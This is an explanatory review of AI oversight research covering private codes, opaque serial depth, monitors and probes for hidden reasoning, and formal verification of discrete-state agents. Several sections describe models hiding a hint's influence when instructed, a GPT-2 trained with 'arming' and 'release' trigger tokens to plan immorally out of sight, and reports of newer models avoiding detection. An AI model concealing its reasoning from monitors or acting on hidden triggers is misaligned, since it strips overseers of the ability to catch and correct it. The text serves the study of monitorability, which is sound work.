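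Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the text is readable. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for its final answer, whatever words it used to get there. If training also penalises length, a model might shorten "check that the pump is off" to "pump off?" and then to "p?", because each change would raise its reward slightly without harming its answers. It could also start using a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. That would be worse for an overseer, because a monitor could read "pump off" in its usual sense and be wrong, whereas AE is obviously a private symbol.

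There is some evidence that good answers don't depend on readable reasoning. Ramji and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose performance improved during reinforcement learning even though its reasoning mixed languages. But researchers have rarely measured how far words drift from their usual meanings, so it is hard to say how serious this drift is.

Sheffield and colleagues count reasoning as natural-language-rooted even when reinforcement learning has made it illegible. They want a criterion that a company can apply before training begins, when nobody knows how legible the text will be. They also expect this drift toward illegibility to be easier to fix than a design that never used words, because reinforcement learning mostly searches among texts that the pre-trained model might have written anyway. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had proposed a stricter standard, under which any training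 incentive other than to write like a person should be weak. That standard would account for drift, but someone would have to decide how much reinforcement learning is too much.

Developers can train a model not to switch languages or write garbled text. Sheffield and colleagues advise caution, because rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can make the reasoning less useful to monitors.

### Naming the concepts in advance

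Before training, designers can also decide what each part of the state will mean. In a concept bottleneck, people choose a list of concepts, such as "valve open" and "pump running", and label examples of each. They then train an intermediate layer of the network to predict those concepts. This gives the layer a link to human meanings, which Eaton and colleagues think vector quantization lacks.

The obvious drawback is the labelling. With 20 concepts and 10,000 training examples, people have to make 200,000 judgements, and they have to make new ones whenever the list of concepts changes. Tamkin and colleagues note that a later version of the method can take the concepts from another source, such as a model trained on both images and text. That saves labour but copies the other model's mistakes.

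People still have to name the codes in a learned codebook, but they do it after training. Tamkin and colleagues' Wikipedia model has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, and every head has a codebook of 10,000 codes, for a total of 3.84 million. At a minute per code, naming them would take 64,000 hours. Many of the codes are probably never active, and a language model could suggest names for the rest, but someone would still have to check them. Zhang and colleagues had only eight codes to name, although they needed a new set of descriptions for each game.

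A concept bottleneck also contains only the concepts its designers thought of. A list of valves and pumps has no entry for an unforeseen plan, though a codebook can develop a code for something nobody expected. The network may perform worse if it has to decide from the listed concepts alone. Designers can add a continuous bypass to restore performance, but unlisted information can then travel through it. Continuous concept values can also carry hidden information. A network that outputs 0.73 for "valve open" in one situation and 0.78 in another could use the difference to record something else. Rounding each value to yes or no would prevent this.

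## How much do monitors lose when reasoning leaves text?

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought loses its main evidence when the model reasons in vectors or private codes instead of text. How much it loses depends on how much reasoning the model can do between readable steps and how much of that reasoning other tools can recover. Researchers have found a way to calculate how much hidden reasoning a design allows, and have tested the recovery tools on small models.

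### Opaque serial depth

In March 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that a system can perform without passing through a readable step. They measure this length in elementary operations. Counting layers would give only a rough measure, because designers disagree about what counts as a layer and some layers perform more operations in sequence than others.

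They treat the network as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations that feed into one another. Each operation either transforms one number or combines two, for example by adding or multiplying them. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so depth counts only the operations on the longest path from input to output. Adding four numbers takes three additions but has a depth of 2, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the sums. In general, adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

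The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The hidden neurons then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
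| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total depth is 9. If people could read the numbers leaving the second hidden layer, the chain would break there into pieces of 6 and 3, and the opaque serial depth would be 6.

In an ordinary language model, each written token ends a chain of opaque computation, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass, however much the model writes.

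Formally, the depth of a network is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function, provided the circuit's size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. The size limit rules out a giant table that lists the answer to every possible input, which would be shallow but exponentially large. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, so all published figures are upper bounds. These are the bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the length of the text in tokens:

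| Model | Bound | At the longest text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 × log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 × log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smallest model's depth and 20 to the largest model's. Calculating such a bound by hand can take hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a program that does it in seconds, although its figures for these models are about 28% higher.

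### How depth grows in other designs

Other designs can be far deeper. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the vectors and K is the number of continuous thoughts. The last column gives the value of each formula for 50 layers, 65,536 tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 1,000 thoughts. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

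| Design | Depth grows like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in words | L × (log T + log D) | 1,400 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 787,000 |
| Transformer with continuous thoughts | K × L × (log T + log D) | 1,400,000 |
| Model with a lasting memory of vectors | no limit | – |

A recurrent network adds a step for every token it reads, and each continuous thought adds another full pass through the layers. If a model can read vectors from a lasting memory, process them and write new ones back, this chain of steps can keep growing from one task to the next.

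The formula for recurrent networks overstates the depth of some popular designs. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, which usually runs as a recurrent network, has a mathematically equivalent form that processes many tokens at once. They estimate that its depth is only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's.

### Redwood's version

Sheffield and colleagues, of Redwood Research, published their own version of the measure in November 2026. The main change is that a step counts as readable only if it is natural-language-rooted. They also allow any operation that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and limit the circuit to 10²⁶ operations. For a standard transformer, this gives roughly

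depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, vectors of 1,152 numbers and a maximum text length of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976.

A more careful count gives 1,954. In 22 of the layers, attention covers at most 512 tokens, and each layer has a depth of 73. In the other 4, attention covers the whole text, and each has a depth of 79 because adding up 32,768 numbers takes six more steps than adding up 512. Choosing the next token adds 32 steps.

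Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for the same model is more than twice as high, mainly because they count steps differently, so depths are comparable only when steps are counted by the same rules. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs should report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's.

The depth of ordinary transformers has grown slowly. Among open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If training compute for leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Running all of a model's layers twice before each token would double depth immediately, and 1,000 steps of Coconut's latent reasoning would multiply it by 1,000.

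A deep chain doesn't always allow much reasoning. In each of its 61 layers, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two normalisation routines with a depth of about 100 each, which adds 12,200 steps. But each routine handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it is very unlikely to contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition, and suggest that a better measure might give less weight to paths that do little computation.

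### A rule that counts only bits

The natural-language-rooted test requires someone to judge how a company trained its model. Sheffield and colleagues considered a simpler rule that counts a step as readable whenever the model outputs only a small number of bits. This rule would pass ordinary text and fail Coconut without anyone having to decide what the outputs mean.

However, the bits-only rule would also pass codes that nobody can read. Each symbol in Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the method with 64 private tokens, carries fewer bits than an ordinary token, so the rule would treat every private symbol as a break in the opaque chain. Under the natural-language-rooted test, none of these symbols breaks the chain, so a sequence of 128 multiplies the depth by 128. For a model as deep as Gemma 3 1B, the depth would be 1,954 under the bits-only rule and about 250,000 under the natural-language-rooted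 test.

Sheffield and colleagues think the rule might still be useful. They suspect that reasoning in vectors will become worthwhile at a smaller scale of training than reasoning in private symbols. If so, a rule that covers vectors would cover the designs companies are most likely to adopt. The rule would also need to close a loophole. A model could do a great deal of computation in one forward pass, store the results in its key-value cache and draw on them for thousands of tokens. Each token would contain few bits, but the model would carry much more information forward. One possible fix is to limit the computation used for any single token relative to the average.

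### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times as deep, or 1.1?

For DiffusionGemma, a Google model, the depth depends almost entirely on whether its intermediate states count as readable. The model generates text by filling a block of 256 positions with random tokens, then revising the whole block up to 48 times, though 12 to 16 revisions are usually enough. Each revision passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that mixes word embeddings much like a soft token.

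*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the depth for both opaque and readable vectors. If the vectors are opaque, all 48 revisions form one chain with a depth of up to 608,016. That is 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the corresponding ordinary model. If people can read the vectors, the chain breaks after every revision and the bound drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

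To find out which figure is more realistic, the researchers removed most of the information from the vectors. One version kept only the eight most likely words at each position, and another kept only the words with a probability above 3%. In both versions, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so it apparently didn't need the information that was removed.

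The remaining words could still have been a private code, so the researchers compared them with the model's final text for 800 prompts from real users. They counted a word as a guess if it matched the final word at that position or at one within ten places, or had a similar meaning to one of those. With the 3% cut-off, over 85% of the words were guesses, even in the earliest revisions. This is good evidence against a private code, although a common word such as "the" could easily match something within ten places by chance. When the researchers kept eight words at every position, many of the words in later revisions matched nothing. These were probably noise, because by then the model was nearly certain of one word and the other seven hardly mattered, but the researchers couldn't rule out that some carried hidden reasoning.

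They also tested whether a monitor could tell from each model's written output what influenced an answer or which method the model used. The monitor did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning. But these answers filled many blocks, and DiffusionGemma writes blocks in order, so its long answers are partly an ordinary chain of thought.

Within a block, the final text can leave out part of the reasoning. In one example, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones. It also had to replace any 3 in the units position with "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor would need a record of the revisions to see how the model got its answer.

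The evidence favours the lower figure for DiffusionGemma as it is now, at least if monitors can see the revisions. Sheffield and colleagues still classify it as a high-depth model, because pre-training on human text didn't give its vectors their meaning. They expect tools for interpreting such vectors to work less well as models grow. Engels and colleagues doubt that their result will hold for every future model. DiffusionGemma's design pulls its vectors towards the embeddings of real words, and they warn that another design, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could make the vectors much harder to read.

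### Tools for reading vectors

When a state isn't readable as it stands, overseers have to rely on tools, and each tool can mislead them in its own way.

Researchers train a probe on examples where they know the answer, such as whether the model was lying. If the lies and truths in these examples also differ in some other way, such as their topic, the probe may learn to recognise that difference instead. A probe can also find information that the model holds but doesn't use.

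The logit lens needs no training. It passes a vector from inside the network through the model's output stage, as if that vector were the final hidden state. If the most likely word is "4", the vector may hold the result of a calculation. But the logit lens always produces some words, even if the vector represents something that no single word can express.

A trained decoder is a network that learns to write out a reasoning step from a vector. Its text is easier to read than the isolated words from a logit lens, but it may include invented steps, as with decoders for learned codes.

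A natural language autoencoder uses one copy of a model to describe an activation in words, and another network to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to contain information about the activation. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that the words don't have to keep their usual meanings. With enough training, the text could become an arbitrary code that looks like English.

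### Detecting the influence of a hint

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov make the most direct comparison so far of reasoning in words and in vectors. They test four versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. One answers directly, another reasons in words, and the other two reason in vectors using CODI and a related method, SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to reconstruct each written reasoning step from the corresponding vector.

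The monitors had to detect whether a hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, in which the user suggested an answer. They counted a case as hint-following if the model gave the suggested answer only when the hint was present. Monitors saw only the version with the hint. The hints were always correct, because models seldom give the same wrong answer by chance, so a monitor could have detected the influence of a wrong hint by checking whether the answer matched it.

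At first the models didn't reliably follow hints. On the GSM8K maths questions, CODI's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the user suggested the right answer. The researchers therefore trained every model to use hints and saved versions during training that relied on hints to different degrees.

The table below gives average scores for two kinds of monitor. A text monitor is a language model trained to spot hint-following from the monitored model's reasoning and answer. The logit lens turns any vectors into words for it. The probe reads the monitored model's activations where it writes its answer. A score is the probability that the monitor rates a random case of hint-following as more suspicious than a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

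| How the model reasons | Maths, text | Maths, probe | Common sense, text | Common sense, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| In words | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| In vectors (CODI) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| In vectors (SIM-CoT) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

How the model reasoned made little difference in maths. On the common-sense questions, the text monitor did worst with the model that reasoned in words. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the model reasons in words or vectors.

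They attribute the difference between the tasks to how often the written reasoning contradicts the answer. If the model calculates 50 but gives the user's suggested answer of 60, a monitor can easily notice the contradiction. When a hint changed a maths answer, the answer contradicted the last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% in other cases. On common-sense questions, the model can usually find plausible reasons for whatever the user suggests. Its reasoning failed to mention the chosen answer in only 26% of hint-following cases, compared with 7% of the others. To test this explanation, they replaced the reasoning in hint-following cases with reasoning about unrelated questions, and the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

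SIM-CoT's built-in decoder gave monitors little help. In maths, a monitor that read the decoder's text scored 0.83, compared with 0.89 using the simpler logit lens and 0.81 using the answers alone. On the common-sense questions, the decoder produced nearly the same uninformative phrase about "People" for every vector.

Monitors did worse on unfamiliar questions when the model reasoned in vectors. When a probe trained on one set of common-sense questions was tested on another, its score fell from 0.81 to 0.76 for the model that reasoned in words. For the two models that reasoned in vectors, it fell from 0.91 to 0.74 (CODI) and from 0.78 to 0.53 (SIM-CoT), the last of which is close to guessing. The drops on new maths questions were much smaller. An agent at work will often face situations that its monitor hasn't seen, so these results matter more for oversight than the scores on familiar questions.

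The probes in the study also had an advantage that overseers often lack, because the researchers knew exactly which behaviour they were looking for and could label examples of it by removing the hint. Relying on a hint is simple behaviour, and a plan that develops over many hidden steps might leave less evidence in the activations at the answer.

### Probing for harmful reasoning

In a study published in April 2026, Ramjee looked for something closer to a hidden plan. The study used GPT-2, trained with the Coconut method on 10,000 short social situations, each paired with a moral line of reasoning and an immoral one.

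Ramjee trained the model to respond to two tokens. An "arming" token was meant to make the model reason immorally but still choose a moral action. Adding a "release" token was meant to make it act on that reasoning. On 1,000 new situations, the model chose a moral action 91.7% of the time with the arming token alone and 93.8% with the release token alone. With both, it chose an immoral action 87.6% of the time. So the arming token changed something inside the model that didn't show in its ordinary answers.

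Ramjee then trained probes to tell cases with both tokens from cases with only the release token, and tested them on telling cases with only the arming token from cases with neither. The model's answers looked much the same in those two test cases. The probes' accuracy was 89.4% on the first continuous thought but only 58.3% on the sixth, where guessing would give 50%. Ramjee suggests that the model plans immorally at first and then suppresses the plan, and recommends that monitors watch the early thoughts.

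A simpler possible explanation is that the probes learned to detect the arming token itself, which was present in every positive example in training and in the test. Traces of an input token could also be strongest in the first thought and fade afterwards. Training the model to respond to several arming tokens and testing the probe on one the probe had never seen would help to separate the two explanations. The study shows that a small model can hide a difference in its continuous thoughts, but not that a probe can recognise harmful reasoning as such.

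### Looped models

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether extra loops make a model's written reasoning less informative. They ran two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, for four, six and eight loops on eight sets of questions. In five of the sets, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition for the model to take into account. Another language model judged whether the written reasoning disclosed the use of this information.

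The score allows for questions that the model could have answered correctly without the guess. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time without the guess and 80% with it. Then at least half of its correct answers with the guess must be due to the guess. If the monitor finds an admission in 30% of those correct answers, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

Extra loops lowered the score on three of the eight sets, but only when the prompt told the model to hide the influence of the user's guess. Under one such instruction, increasing the loops from four to eight lowered the smaller model's score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic puzzles, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other sets were fairly stable. Neither shorter reasoning nor worse answers explained the drops. In some examples, the model with more loops treated the guess as a check on its own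 work, or didn't mention it at all.

The researchers also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model built to run its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. With normal prompts, it averaged 81%, while the ordinary models scored between 67% and 77%. The models also differ in training and abilities, so this doesn't show that looping helps monitors. But it does suggest that a moderate increase in depth needn't make a model's reasoning less open to monitoring. The Ouro results show that extra depth can matter when a model has a reason to hide something, although Ouro normally uses four loops and may behave unusually with eight.

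### How reliable is written reasoning?

Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, so monitors lose only a partial account when it disappears. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested whether models settle on an answer at the same time as their text does. After each written step, they used the logit lens to estimate how likely the model was to give the correct answer, and counted the model as settled if that probability exceeded 30%. They then checked whether the text had already stated that answer.

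Suppose a model solves a problem in ten steps, settling on the answer at step 2 but not writing it until step 8. The two measures disagree at steps 2 to 7 and agree at the other four, so agreement is 40%. Across nine models and seven sets of questions, agreement averaged 61.9%, ranging from 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on one logic test to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA.

In 58% of the mismatches, the model's internal answer barely changed while the model kept writing out reasoning. Replacing the text of such steps with other text had almost no effect on accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that much of this text doesn't help the model find its answer, even though it looks like careful thought.

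The logit lens may exaggerate the problem. On a question with two possible answers, a completely undecided model would give each a probability of about 50% and count as settled, although the researchers report similar results for thresholds from 10% to 50%. The method also tracks only the answer, so it could miss any checking the model does after settling on the right one. When a task is too hard to finish in one forward pass, the text is more likely to contain reasoning that matters.

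Despite these faults, written reasoning helps monitors a great deal. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read a model's chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that a smaller model that reasons for longer could be as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and easier to monitor, but would need more computing power to run.

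This advantage shrinks if models no longer need to write. Britain's AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor and colleagues, who wrote the technical report behind it, say that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at avoiding detection in tests.

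A change in depth probably doesn't explain all of this. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. A student's minutes don't translate directly into steps of computation, but a model can also learn to use its depth better. A limit on opaque serial depth would rule out the most extreme designs, such as models that run thousands of continuous thoughts in a row, but it wouldn't stop an ordinary transformer from solving harder problems without writing down its reasoning.

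## Does a discrete state make an agent easier to verify?

Model checking works through a finite list of states, so discrete states can make an agent easier to verify, but only if the list is short and someone can show that it describes the real agent.

### How model checking works

A model checker takes a list of states, the probability of each move between them, and a property to check. Suppose an agent can be working, finished or unsafe. At each step, a working agent keeps working with probability 0.90, finishes with probability 0.08 and becomes unsafe with probability 0.02. A finished or unsafe agent stays that way.

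The simplest check is whether the agent can ever become unsafe. The checker follows every possible move from the starting state and finds the unsafe state after one step, so the rule "never unsafe" fails. If no path led to that state, the rule would hold for every run of the model, however long.

The checker can also calculate how often the rule fails. Let p be the chance that a working agent ever becomes unsafe. It either does so at the next step or keeps working and faces the same chance again:

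p = 0.02 + 0.90 × p

The solution is p = 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2. The chance of becoming unsafe is 13.0% within 10 steps and 19.9% within 50 steps. A larger model has one such equation for each state, and programs such as PRISM and Storm solve them together.

### When the model is slightly wrong

This answer is exact for the model, but the real agent may behave a little differently. One measure of the difference is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the real agent becomes unsafe with probability 0.021 and finishes with probability 0.079, the model is off by 0.001 by this measure.

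Such errors can add up. Suppose the model and the agent run side by side and their distributions never differ by more than 0.001. We can then pair their random choices so that the chance of their making different moves is at most 0.001 at each step. Over 50 steps, the chance that they ever make different moves is at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. If they always make the same moves, either both are unsafe or neither is, so the estimate of 19.9% can be wrong by at most 5 percentage points.

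The true risk therefore lies between 14.9% and 24.9%. This proves the risk is below 25%, but not that it is below 20%. Over 1,000 steps the possible error reaches 100 points, so the bound becomes useless.

The bound is a worst case. With the probabilities of 0.021 and 0.079, the risk rises only to 21%, mainly because the average run lasts just ten steps. But nobody can rely on that smaller figure without knowing more about where the model is wrong.

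### Learning a finite model with a guarantee

Most agents don't have a short list of states built in, so researchers have tried to learn one. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021), Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez start with an agent that already performs a task in a continuous world. They train an encoder to turn each situation into a code of 9 to 16 bits, a size chosen so that model checkers could handle it. They also learn the probability of moving from one code to another, and train a new agent that imitates the original but receives only the codes.

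The model checker then examines this imitator, so the guarantee applies only if the developer deploys the imitator in place of the original. This replacement seems to sacrifice little performance, since in tests on five standard control tasks the imitators eventually scored about as well as the agents they copied.

The guarantee limits the gap between the failure probability in the finite model and the one in the real world:

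average gap ≤ γ × L / (1 − γ)

L is the model's average error per step, in total variation. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later failures by multiplying the probability of a failure at step t by γ^t. With γ at 0.99, the multiplier γ / (1 − γ) is 99, which plays the same role as the 50 steps in the earlier example. Discounting would lower the 0.2 in that example to 0.18, but a failure at step 200 would count for only 0.13 of its real probability, so the discounted figure can be low even when late failures are likely.

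To estimate L, the researchers run the agent and record the probability the model gave to the code that came next. If that probability averages 0.6, the estimated error is 0.4. About 33,000 steps are enough to get within 0.01 of the right value with 99.5% confidence. Getting within 0.001 would take 100 times as many.

The first version was hard to train. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the encoder could end up using only two codes, much like the codebook collapse described earlier. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, avoided this with a different training objective and trained imitators up to ten times faster. The table gives their results with γ at 0.99, and its last column applies the formula above to their estimates of L.

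| Task | States in the model | Discounted failure probability | Error per step (L) | Guaranteed limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.032 | 0.40 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0 | 0.38 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.65 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.070 | 0.13 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.54 | 53.4 |

Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a limit of 13 or more is uninformative. To guarantee CartPole's failure probability to within 0.05, the error per step would need to be about 0.0005, roughly 1/800 of what it was. The failure probabilities in the table are correct for the finite models, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they are close to those of the real tasks.

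The errors are large because each code covers many situations. A nearly upright pole may keep the same code at the next step or move to another, depending on its exact angle. The code doesn't record that angle, so the model can only give each outcome a probability. These errors may largely cancel out over a whole run, which would make the real gap far smaller than the limit. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the total discounted reward each model predicted with the reward the agent earned. The difference was 0.04 for LunarLander and between 2.2 and 4.3 for the other tasks. This test provides useful evidence about the models' accuracy but doesn't prove it.

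Even a tight limit would apply only on average, over the situations that the agent usually meets. Delgrange and colleagues also give a limit for how differently two particular situations with the same code can turn out, but it gets looser as those situations get rarer. If each situation accounts for one step in 10,000, the limit is 20,000 times the average limit. Accidents often happen in rare situations, where this guarantee is weakest.

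Researchers have mostly used the method for small control problems. The 2023 paper calls it "laborious" to imitate agents that are very sensitive to noise, such as those in robot simulations.

### Extracting a state machine from a trained agent

Another approach is to look for a finite-state machine in the agent's memory. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) started with recurrent networks that had learned to play Atari games. They trained small autoencoders to compress each network's memory vector and its representation of the current image into units that can only be −1, 0 or 1. They then inserted the autoencoders into the network and, where the score dropped, trained the combined network further to imitate the original one.

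The researchers then let the network play and recorded every combination of units that occurred. Each distinct combination of memory units became a state, and each recorded move became an entry in a transition table. Finally, a standard algorithm merged states that led to the same behaviour. These are the best-scoring machines for each game:

| Game | Original score | Machine's score | States recorded | States after merging |
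|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 |

Some of the machines are easy to understand. The Pong agent needs no memory, because each compressed image leads to the same action whatever came before. The Freeway agent always moves up, and the Bowling agent ignores the screen and repeats a fixed series of actions.

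The lower scores in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations that the autoencoders reproduced badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The machine never pressed it, so the game timed out. A machine can therefore match the original agent almost all the time and still fail at an important moment, which is a serious problem if it is used to prove something about that agent.

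The transition table also contains only recorded moves, so it has no entry for a pair of state and image that never occurred. The Breakout machine had 1,898 states and 1,874 compressed images before merging, which makes more than 3.5 million possible pairs. A model checker could prove that no recorded path leads to a bad action, but an unfamiliar image might start a path that isn't in the table.

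A complete machine describes only the agent, so a checker also needs a model of the surroundings to find out whether a robot will hit a wall. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapts Koul and colleagues' method to tasks where such a model exists. With three memory units, for example, the agent has at most 27 memory states, which a checker can combine with the states of the surroundings. This gives a much stronger result, but someone must already have described the surroundings as a finite model.

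Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that merging states made the finite-state machines harder to understand. In Pong, a single merged state covered frames that looked different to a person. Merging preserves the agent's actions, so properties that concern only those actions can still be checked. But a property that depends on where the ball is may no longer be checkable from the merged states.

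They therefore kept the original states and looked for ones where the agent's next move depended on what it saw. They removed these choices one at a time and checked whether the score fell. In all seven Atari games they tested, they could remove every choice without lowering the score, leaving an agent that played a fixed series of moves without looking at the screen. This worked because the games were deterministic. The small Atari machines are therefore weak evidence that agents in less predictable worlds have small machines inside them.

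The results were less tidy with more randomness. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land safely, the machines had about 1,400 states, and pruning left nearly 200 or more decision points. Merging cut one machine to 19 states but lowered its score from 205 to 147. In random versions of the Atari games, different episodes mostly went through different states, so a list of recorded states would be of little use to a model checker.

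CartPole was the best case. Its pruned machine had four states and two real decisions, which followed a sensible rule of pushing the cart left until the pole's speed passed a threshold, then pushing it right.

### State explosion

The models that Delgrange and colleagues checked had at most 16,384 states. DreamerV2's categories take 160 bits, which allows about 10^48 states. A computer examining a billion states per second would need more than 10^31 years to examine them all. Every extra bit doubles the number of states, a problem called state explosion.

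Text has even more possible states: a 500-token note drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^2,500 possible versions. A language agent's notes therefore can't be checked in this way, even though words are discrete.

An agent usually visits only a tiny fraction of its possible states. The memory units in the smaller Pong machines allow about 3 × 10^30 combinations, of which fewer than 400 occurred. But verification has to cover every state the agent could reach, and watching it play doesn't show which states those are. Model checkers can sometimes describe a huge set of states with one short formula instead of listing them. This works well when simple rules govern the transitions, as in many computer chips, and less well when a neural network computes them.

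Using fewer codes makes checking easier but makes the model less accurate, because more situations share the same code. In CartPole, 512 states were trivial to check but left an error of 0.40 per step.

### What the codes leave unproved

A proof about codes also depends on the encoder that assigns them. Suppose a model checker proves that an agent never opens the valve when the code is "pump running". If glare on the camera causes the encoder to mistake a running pump for a stopped one, the proof still holds for the codes, but the agent may open the valve while the pump is running. Using a discrete state therefore moves part of the verification problem into the encoder, which is a neural network with continuous inputs.

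The codes must also contain the facts needed to check the property. Delgrange and colleagues ensure this by reserving some bits for labels, such as whether the pole is at an unsafe angle. They take these labels from the known state of the task instead of predicting them with a network. Learned codes like those of IRIS, most of which had no consistent meaning, have no such bits. A continuous bypass causes the same problem, because the property may depend on information stored only in the vector.

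This makes hand-chosen labels more useful for verification than a learned codebook. Hand-chosen labels work best where sensors directly measure the relevant facts, such as a valve's position or a joint's angle. For a rule such as "don't mislead the user", nobody knows how to compute the label reliably.

### Does low precision make networks easy to check?

Complexity theory gives little reason to think that we can verify a network directly by running it with low-precision numbers, even though each number then has few possible values.

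The basic verification question is whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) study this question for ReLU networks in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. With exact arithmetic, the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed bad input can be checked quickly, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case.

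The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each one is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero. Once someone fixes which are on, the rest of the network is a set of linear equations, and a computer can solve the problem quickly. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 10^90.

The proof that no easy method is likely to exist works by building logic puzzles out of ReLUs. Let A, B and C each be 0 for false or 1 for true, and let S be their sum. The network can compute "A or B or C" as

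ReLU(S) − ReLU(S − 1)

If all three are false, the result is 0. If two are true, it is 2 − 1 = 1. We can combine such pieces into a network that outputs 1 only when its input solves a given puzzle. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

These pieces need only the numbers 0, ½ and 1, so they also work at low precision. Alsmann and colleagues prove that verification stays NP-complete for quantized networks, whose weights and calculations use a fixed number of bits. They don't find this surprising, because rounding can make problems harder. For example, linear problems with real-valued unknowns can be solved quickly, but they become NP-complete when some unknowns must be whole numbers.

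An earlier paper, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020), argued that quantized networks are harder to verify than those with exact arithmetic because the problem is PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. Alsmann and colleagues trace the difference to how the problem is stated. The earlier result lets the property refer to individual bits and treats the number of bits as part of the question. A question can then specify million-bit arithmetic in seven digits, so the numbers can be exponentially longer than the question. If the precision is built into the network, verification is NP-complete even for properties about individual bits.

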